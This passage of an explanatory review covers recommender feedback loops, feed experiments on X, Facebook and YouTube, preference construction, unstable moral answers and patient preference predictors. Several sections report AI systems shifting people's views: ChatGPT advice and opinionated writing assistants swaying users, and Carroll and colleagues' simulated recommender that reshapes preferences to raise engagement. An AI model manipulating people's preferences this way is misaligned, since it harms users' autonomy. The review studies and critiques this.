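The evidence on overall sales was clearer for Amazon. With one recommender, coffee sold 36% more when users followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between customers more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. On Last.fm, the overlap never rose by more than about 15%.

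In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula for users' choices with a language model that simulates each user. Over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining, the range of product categories that users saw shrank in almost every case. It generally shrank less with newer generative recommenders, which generate a code for each item much as a language model generates text, than with conventional ones, which score items directly. For office products, the overlap between users' recommendations reached 0.22 with the worst conventional system and 0.06 with the best generative one. But each simulated user had to pick one of five recommended items every time, while real people can ignore all five, search for something else or leave.

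### Experiments on real feeds

Simulations show what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes, so researchers have also changed what real people see. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content users saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

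In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to create filter bubbles by manipulating recommendations on a YouTube-like site they had built. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in the short term. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab reports in *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* that participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that academic experiments can't reliably detect small effects.

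YouTube's real recommendations may not be especially partisan. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used bots that started with the viewing histories of real users. Some bots kept copying what the user watched, while others followed the recommendations according to fixed rules. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, summarised the result in a post quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024). He wrote that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. Users' own choices therefore seem to explain more of their partisan viewing than the recommendations do.

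Two experiments on X did find effects on attitudes. In one, researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down in users' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed affective polarisation. The researchers designed those rankings themselves, so the result shows that a feed can change polarisation but not whether X's own ranking does.

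Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users, 76% of whom had been using the algorithmic feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey form four groups:

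| Percentage who... | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

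Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of attitudes to policies and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to the 55th. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

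X's algorithm also changed what people saw. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't fit the usual idea of a filter bubble. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. A system that only reinforced what each person already believed should also have moved Democrats to the left. But the algorithm also gave each side more posts from activists who shared its politics, and opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

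### Why switching off changed nothing

The accounts people follow probably explain much of the asymmetry. When X's algorithm shows someone a post from a conservative activist they don't follow, they may follow that activist. If they later switch the algorithm off, the activist's posts still appear in their chronological feed because they still follow the account.

The data support each of these steps. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off didn't change whom they followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed ended up with chronological feeds in which posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of those who hadn't switched.

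This could also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, though nobody has tested it there. Most people in that study had presumably used the ranked feeds for years, so any effect on whom they followed would have come before the experiment began. On X, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but people who wanted more control over their feed may have reacted differently for reasons the survey didn't record.

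### What the evidence supports

The strong form of the filter bubble hypothesis is that personalised systems confine most people to a narrow range of views and drive them apart. The evidence is mostly against this. The Reuters Institute's review reports estimates that 6 to 8% of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. It also finds that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more diverse news, and that the few people in echo chambers are mostly there by choice. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube found no sign that ranking drives people apart. However, none of them followed people from their first exposure through years of use, and a slow feedback loop might take that long.

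A weaker form of the claim is that ranking affects what people see and can shift some of their opinions, by an amount that depends on the platform and the person. Both experiments on X support this. Narrower exposure is a less certain cause of these shifts, since X's algorithm moved opinions while widening what Democrats saw. The results also make it harder to separate a filter bubble from a self-chosen echo chamber. The users in Gauthier and colleagues' study chose to follow the activists, but many would not have done so if the algorithm hadn't shown them the posts.

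### When a value predictor creates a loop

No study seems to have directly tested whether predicting people's values creates a feedback loop. Filling the gaps in a completed survey can't create one, because the predictions don't affect what anyone answers. A loop can form only if the predictions influence what people see or which questions they get, their reactions become data for later predictions, and the system gets too little independent evidence to correct its mistakes.

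An assistant that drafts decisions for people could meet all these conditions. Suppose it predicts from a few answers that Ana puts family before career, and suggests plans that fit. Changing a plan takes effort, so she accepts 80% of reasonable suggestions, whether they favour family or career. After 50 suggestions, the assistant has recorded 40 choices in favour of family and 10 against, and its prediction looks well supported. Had it started with the opposite guess, it would have recorded 40 choices in favour of career. The data would support either starting guess, so they contain almost no information about Ana's priorities.

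The loop would be stronger if the system counted silence as agreement, or trained on its own predictions as if they were Ana's answers. It would be stronger still if the suggestions changed her mind, as in Jiang and colleagues' model. Someone who watches a badly recommended film usually knows that they didn't enjoy it, which is a safeguard, but a wrong prediction about a moral question that Ana has hardly considered may sound plausible to her.

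### Exploring and asking again

Exploration means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't look best, to learn more about it. If the news app gave one article in ten to the topic with the lower average, Ines would see about ten more articles about B in the next hundred. She would probably like six of them, which would raise B's average from 0 to 6/11, or 0.55. The two topics would then look about equally good, and chance would put each ahead some of the time.

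If she really disliked B and enjoyed only 10% of those articles, the exploration would cost her about five enjoyable articles in a hundred. A system can reduce this cost by exploring mainly where it is uncertain. One of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tested, called an upper confidence bound, gives each option the score

$$\text{average response} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+t\ln^2 t)}{n}}$$

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is how often the system has shown the option. Suppose that after ten articles, Ines has liked six of nine about A and hasn't liked the only one about B. Topic A scores 0.67 + 0.94 = 1.61 and B scores 0 + 2.82 = 2.82, so the app tries B again. As responses to B accumulate, its bonus shrinks.

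The same idea works for Ana. If the assistant sometimes suggests a plan that puts career first, and she accepts 80% of those as well, her acceptances show no preference. If she accepts 90% of the family plans and 60% of the career plans, the difference is evidence that she leans towards family. An adaptive questionnaire already explores in a sense, because it selects the questions whose answers are most uncertain.

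Exploration is less reliable when exposure changes people. Jiang and colleagues found that adding random exploration to a system that already knows a user's interests can speed up the drift to extremes, because it helps the system find the items that reinforce interest fastest. They propose limiting how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. An assistant could similarly avoid repeatedly giving Ana the same kind of argument.

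On some moral questions, exploring by acting would be wrong. Nobody should test a prediction about a patient's views on life support by acting against it to see whether the family objects. The system can ask instead, but it should do so before revealing its prediction, which could influence the answer. It should also repeat some questions whose answers it seems able to predict well, because a feedback loop would otherwise stop it from asking them.

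If every question has at least a 5% chance of being asked, whatever the prediction, then no propensity is zero and inverse-propensity weighting is possible again, though its estimates would be noisy. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting reduced homogenisation and made users better off. They also advise recording what the system was recommending at the time of each response, so that developers can later separate its influence from the person's preferences.

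Asking people again can't undo the influence a system has already had on them. If an assistant has spent a year giving Ana reasons to put family first, her new answer may be sincere and still result from those reasons. Comparing it with her earlier answers would show that her view had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. To distinguish the assistant's influence from an ordinary change of mind, its developers would have to randomly vary what it suggests to different people. They would have to do this from the first day, because on X the algorithm's effects remained after people switched it off.

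## Preference construction and unstable moral answers

A person's answer to a moral question can change even when no feed or assistant has influenced them. Ana might say in May that assisted dying should be legal and in June that it shouldn't. A system that used her May answer to predict her June one would be wrong, but perhaps no system could have predicted it, because she may not have had a settled view in either month.

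The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so that the method of asking affects the answer. This is called preference construction. Their main evidence was the preference reversal. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they gave students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
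- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Many students chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

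Nearly all the reversals went the same way, whereas carelessness would have produced them in both directions. A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Each method can therefore give consistent answers that contradict the other's.

People's choices also depend on which other options are available. *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems* gives the example of an internet plan A with 10 GB for 30 a month and a plan B with 5 GB for 15. Adding a third plan with 12 GB for 50 makes A more attractive, because A has nearly as much data as the new plan for much less money. Someone might choose B when offered only A and B, but A when offered all three. Matrix factorization can't represent this change, because it gives each person one predicted score for A and one for B, whatever else is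 available.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people construct only some of their preferences. Someone who has eaten vanilla ice cream a hundred times knows whether they like it. People are more likely to construct a preference when a question is unfamiliar or sets important considerations against each other, as many moral questions do.

### Four reasons for a different answer

Ana's change of answer could have several explanations, and each one calls for a different response from a predictor.

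| Reason | What happened | What to predict from |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Ana misread the question or ticked the wrong box | The average of several answers |
| Construction | The June survey had just asked about painful illnesses | Answers to several versions of the question |
| Persuasion | A campaign or an AI assistant changed her mind | The earlier or later answer, depending on whether she accepts that influence |
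| Considered change | She studied how such laws work elsewhere | The later answer |

We can't tell from the two answers alone which explanation is right. The categories also overlap, since a campaigner with a good argument can persuade Ana by giving her something to consider.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Recommender systems often show people a predicted rating before asking for their own. On MovieLens, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (*Is seeing believing?*, 2003) randomly raised some of the displayed predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone. Users' ratings shifted in the same direction as the altered predictions. Sami adds in lecture slides about this research (*Explanations and Interface Variations*, 2009) that people who rated a film again gave the same rating about 60% of the time, and were more consistent when they saw an accurate prediction.

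*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect in the laboratory. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a TV comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted their rating, but the prediction was either 1.5 or 4.5, chosen at random.

| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
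|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system still in development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The effect was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode, so it probably changed how they judged the episode rather than how much they enjoyed it. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that people treated the prediction partly as evidence, so the effect would be a mix of preference construction and persuasion. But each group had only about 30 people.

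The effect also occurs with real predictions. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, predicted how people would rate jokes, then raised or lowered some of the predictions by one star. They tested seven ways of displaying the predictions. Ratings after a raised prediction were 0.45 to 0.80 stars higher than after a lowered one. The effect was largest when the prediction was shown as a precise number and smallest with a simple two-way display, but no display eliminated it.

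In a second experiment, the gap was 0.70 to 0.79 stars when people gave their rating in the same format as the prediction, and 0.49 to 0.55 when the formats differed. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people give more weight to information that matches the form of the answer.

### How displayed predictions distort accuracy

These shifts make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Suppose a person would rate an item *t* without seeing a prediction, but sees the prediction *r̂* and moves a fraction *a* of the way towards it. The recorded rating *r* and the measured error are then

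$$r=t+a(\hat r-t),\qquad r-\hat r=(1-a)(t-\hat r)$$

In the TV experiment, predictions three stars apart produced ratings 0.70 stars apart, so *a* was about 0.23. The joke experiments with seven displays imply values of *a* between 0.22 and 0.40. If *a* is 0.25, every error shrinks by a quarter, and an RMSE of 1.00 falls to 0.75. A company could therefore get more than twice the improvement that won the Netflix Prize just by showing its predictions before asking for ratings.

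Testing on hidden ratings doesn't solve this, because the hidden ratings have shifted too. It can also favour an old system over a better replacement, since people gave those ratings after seeing the old system's predictions. Cosley and colleagues point out that the influenced ratings may also be less useful for making recommendations to other people.

If we knew *a*, we could reverse the effect. A rating of 3.25 after a prediction of 4 would become (3.25 − 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 3. But *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings afterwards works poorly, probably because the effect varies between people and items. Someone who ignored the prediction and meant 3.25 would have their rating wrongly changed to 3. It is safer to collect at least some answers without showing a prediction.

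An assistant that asks Ana to confirm its guess about her view on assisted dying could distort its data in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect would be for moral questions.

### The noise ceiling

Even without displayed predictions, people's inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. We can think of each answer as a stable part plus noise that nobody could predict. Reliability is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from the stable part, so

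$$R^2\le 1-\frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{variance of the answers}}=\text{reliability}$$

Suppose people's answers have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is noise. A predictor that matched the stable part exactly would still have an average squared error of 0.3, so its R² would be 0.7, the same as the reliability of the answers. If the noise is independent each time, we can estimate reliability by asking people twice and correlating their answers.

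How good a score is depends on this ceiling. The median R² of 0.47 in Over and Greenberg's study of moral judgements would be two-thirds of the ceiling if the reliability were 0.7, and nearly equal to it if the reliability were 0.5.

The ceiling on accuracy is higher than what we get by using a person's first answer to predict their second, because both answers contain noise. With a reliability of 0.7, the first answer accounts for only 0.7² = 49% of the variance in the second. Similarly, someone who says yes 86% of the time gives the same answer twice only 76% of the time, but always predicting yes would be right 86% of the time. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. That rate is a useful benchmark, but a model could beat it.

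Film ratings are fairly reliable. *Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) found a correlation of 0.83 between ratings of the same films six weeks apart. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) had 118 people rate 100 films three times. The RMSE between a person's ratings on different occasions ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison. Both ratings contain noise, so dividing by √2 gives a minimum prediction error of 0.39 to 0.58 stars. The winning Netflix Prize entry had an RMSE of 0.86, so noise of this size would explain between a fifth and a half of its squared error. The comparison is rough because the people and films were different.

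Averaging several answers from each person raises the ceiling if the differences between them are random. If one answer has a reliability of 0.7, the average of four has a reliability of 0.90. Averaging doesn't remove an influence that is the same every time, such as a leading question. When a test repeats the same wording, that influence is measured as part of the stable answer, so high reliability doesn't show that people had the view before anyone asked.

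### Repeated moral questions

The most detailed evidence on moral answers comes from questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people these questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise.

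The paper measures how often each person chose the patient they usually chose. People did so at least 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial ones, where the minimum possible is 50%. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six questions. The paper also cites a study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20% of participants changed their answer.

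Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the kidney results. People took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal. Someone with that view could choose differently each time without changing their values.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80 to 83% of pairs, depending on the type of model. That figure would have been only 89% for someone who always followed a fixed rule, because each session contained too few answers to identify the rule exactly. So roughly half of the disagreement came from the limits of the data and the rest from people's inconsistency.

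In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers then trained a neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also mostly got worse as time passed after training.

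Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A predictor should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if they had worked out what mattered, but the choices look the same either way.

Asking people for their reasons can help. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) interviewed people about similar choices, and while explaining their reasoning, four changed their minds about whether a characteristic was relevant. For two of them, the characteristic was whether a patient had dependants. These changes look considered, but people might have invented reasons because the interviewer asked for them.

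### Defending an opinion they had rejected

People can give sincere reasons for a view they have just rejected. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch what a person chose and see whether they notice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. When the researchers handed them the photograph they had rejected, people missed 87% of the switches at the time.

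Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements were either general principles or current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements that participants had to read aloud and discuss, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted". The ratings stayed the same, so they now expressed the opposite opinion.

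Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately and said afterwards that they had noticed a few more, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters read transcripts of the discussions without knowing the original answers, and judged that 53% of participants had clearly argued against their original opinion at least once.

People noticed more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme ratings. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general noticed no more reversals than others.

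The participants may still have had opinions beforehand, but their explanations provide little evidence of what those were. They had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in, and some may have reconstructed an argument to fit it. The new view may also last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in earlier experiments, people's liking for the switched option increased immediately afterwards. If an assistant wrongly tells Ana what she said last month, she might therefore sincerely defend a view she never expressed.

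AI advice can also affect moral answers. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans a trolley problem with advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The study measured answers immediately after one piece of advice, so it can't show whether people had changed their minds for good or constructed an answer from the material in front of them.

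A writing assistant can influence people's opinions without appearing to give advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected the opinions they expressed in their writing and in a survey afterwards.

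### Is there anything to predict?

These findings could support a more fundamental objection to predicting values:

1. A prediction can be right only if there is a fact for it to be right about.
2. If a person constructs a value when asked, there is no fact about that value beforehand.
3. People construct many of their moral values in this way.
4. So for many moral values, there is nothing to predict before asking.

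The first premise is true, but the fact can be in the future. A weather forecast can be right about rain that hasn't fallen yet. Similarly, we can predict that Ana will say yes to a question tomorrow, even if she has never thought about it. The objection therefore applies to claims about what Ana already values, which an adviser or proxy would usually need, but not to predictions of her answers.

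One reply is that people have stable core values and construct only their answers to specific questions. The easy kidney questions are weak evidence for this. People answered them almost identically every time, but over 99% of all answers to those questions were also the same, so there were hardly any individual differences to predict. The controversial questions are better evidence. On one of them, participants' choices split 53 to 47, so predicting the more common choice for everyone would be right 53% of the time, compared with 86% for predicting each person's usual choice. Participants therefore differed in some stable way, at least over two weeks and with the same form of question. That is strong evidence against applying the third premise to every moral answer, though it doesn't show that the stable part was a core value.

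The second premise also leaves out dispositions. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and Ana may be disposed to support assisted dying before anyone asks her. If she would give the same answer to many fair versions of the question, we can reasonably say she already holds the view. If her answer would change with the version, as in preference reversals, there are still facts about how she would respond to each, but no single answer we can call her view. A predictor should then treat the versions as separate columns in the rating matrix and tell the user that the answers differ.

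A prediction could also be about Ana's considered judgement, and it can be right even if she hasn't reached that judgement yet. But reflection can also construct an answer. If hearing the arguments in a different order would lead her to a different conclusion, and neither order is better, she has more than one possible considered judgement. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the order in which people hear arguments and giving them time to think. If their conclusions converged, researchers would have a stable target to predict. Otherwise, predicting a range of conclusions would be more accurate than predicting just one.

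The objection therefore fails as a general argument, but it holds in some cases. If a person has no view independent of how we ask, more data about them can improve predictions of their answers without revealing what they value.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) were concerned that a recommender system trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Their paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way for designers to estimate how a system would change people's preferences before deploying it.

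Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what people saw and chose, so that it can infer their changing preferences.
2. Use the model to simulate how people's preferences would develop with a new recommender.
3. Compare those preferences with ones that the designers consider safe, and penalise the recommender for choosing items that people would value less under the safe preferences.

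The value of an item is again the dot product of a person's preferences and the item's features. Suppose Ana's preferences start at (1, 0) and a recommender shifts them to (0, 1). An item with features (0, 1) would have been worth 0 to her at the start and is now worth 1. We would miss this change if we looked only at her current satisfaction.

Carroll and colleagues used two sets of safe preferences: people's initial preferences and those they would develop if they saw random recommendations. The training objective gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items under current, initial and random-feed preferences. The table shows the total values in a simulation where the researchers knew how preferences changed.

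| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system satisfied people best when judged by the preferences it had given them, but its choices had negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by 30%, a drop many companies would consider significant.

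In practice, designers would have to estimate preferences from choices. When the researchers did this, the method still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised system's combined score at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, so it could seriously understate a harmful shift.

All of this took place in simulation, and real people may change in more complicated ways. The method was given a formula for how preferences lead to choices, although it still worked fairly well when the formula was somewhat wrong. The simulated people were also designed to be more predictable when they had certain preferences, which gave the system an incentive to manipulate them.

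Choosing the baseline is harder than calculating the penalty. If we use Ana's initial preferences, we penalise a system for helping her learn something. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want systems to keep people's preferences fixed. Initial preferences can also reflect earlier influence, since the effects of X's algorithm persisted after users switched it off.

The random-feed baseline allows people to change, but a random feed influences them too. If nine in ten available articles oppose assisted dying, random recommendations will mostly show Ana arguments against it. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare how people change under a recommender with how they would change if they could see and process all the available content and had full control over their own development, but nobody can collect data on that. Removing the recommender isn't neutral either,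 because friends, newspapers and advertisers would still influence her.

A baseline of this kind can't separate persuasion from considered change, because it measures how far preferences moved and not why. Ana could reach the same new position through flattery or a month of careful reading, and the penalty would be the same. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but Hall and colleagues' participants gave reasons for changes of mind that had never happened.

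## Acting on a predicted value

An assistant that misjudges Ana's views can ask her again, but doctors sometimes have to work out what a patient wants when the patient can't answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. An ambulance crew revived her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

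In many countries, whoever decides for S should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that we should decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the factual question. The main alternative standard, best interests, is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's wellbeing.

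### How well relatives predict

Doctors usually turn to relatives. Researchers test how much relatives know by asking people which treatments they would want in imaginary scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and asking a relative or another representative to guess their answers. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy was 79% for scenarios involving the patient's current health but only 58% for dementia. Representatives were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

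More recent reviews give similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, with individual studies ranging from 33% to 100%.

These percentages mean little without a baseline. A study of imaginary strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates guessed correctly 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients said yes, so guessing yes for everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

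*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap among 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over. If they lost mental capacity and doctors thought recovery unlikely, 94.6% would refuse life-prolonging treatment. Only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer, though about half of the others said they didn't know. Opinion was more divided on resuscitation after cardiac arrest, and 27.3% were wrong about what their partner wanted. Yet more than 80% felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.

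### Predicting from similar patients or personal records

A computer could also predict a patient's choice from what most people want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule that ignored everything about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios, so knowing the patient gave relatives no measurable advantage. However, these scenarios were easier than average, and the researchers had to interpret vague descriptions such as "unlikely" to recover.

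Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this idea in 2014 as the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, a large survey would ask people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. It might show, for example, that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding.

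Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version that relies mainly on the patient's own words. Developers would further train, or fine-tune, a language model on data such as S's emails, medical records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. They could train it for longer on the medical material so that it counted for more than her shopping history. The model might predict that S, unlike most similar women, would want the feeding to continue. Developers would also try to make it predict how certain she was and how much say she would want her family to have.

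This version is still untested. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are working on a prototype. The closest test so far is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a team that includes Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the personalised proposal. The team used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want resuscitation. One model used demographics, another used information likely to be in hospital records, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the respondents' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

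The best model was probably only modestly more accurate than a simple guess. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey programme, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. Predicting yes for everyone would therefore have been about seven percentage points less accurate than the best model.

Language models have had mixed results when predicting a person's choices from a sample of their other choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, correctly predicted about 70% of people's choices between treatments. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), seeing 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney barely helped language models predict that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the examples contained useful information.

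Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because a preprint of Park and colleagues' interview study reported a score of about 85%. They suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the score was relative to how often participants repeated their own answers. If people repeat about 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means a raw accuracy of 68%, the same as the average for relatives.

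### The argument for acting on a prediction

We can set out the case for using these predictions as follows:

1. People who are alike in their known values tend to be alike in their unknown ones.
2. So a prediction based on someone's known values is evidence of their unknown ones.
3. When we can't ask someone, the best available evidence of what they value should guide the decision.
4. So when we can't ask someone and a prediction is the best available evidence, it should guide the decision.

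The tendency in step 1 holds only on average, and predictions based on it are most likely to be wrong about unusual people. Shalowitz and colleagues' rule is an extreme case. In a survey they cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that everyone would refuse, so it is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive. More data would help identify some of these people, but the survey and reward models discussed earlier were also less accurate for minorities. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Participants worried that predictions would be biased against minority groups and that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

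Earp and colleagues reply that if there is enough data about a patient, it doesn't matter whether the patient resembles anyone else. That seems too strong. A language model can work out what S's emails imply about tube feeding only because it was trained on other people's writing. Starke and Jox warn that the model could default to the most common view in its training data. A better reply is that relatives often make a similar mistake by assuming that the patient shares their preferences. Step 1 requires only a tendency, so the objection doesn't refute it. But predictions about unusual people should be given less confidence, and developers should measure accuracy for those people separately.

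Another objection is that other people's answers are not S's reasons. She might want to live because of her faith, while the women who resemble her on paper have no religion. Some critics think respecting her autonomy takes more than an accurate prediction. On the strictest version, whoever decides for her should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she used or would have used herself.

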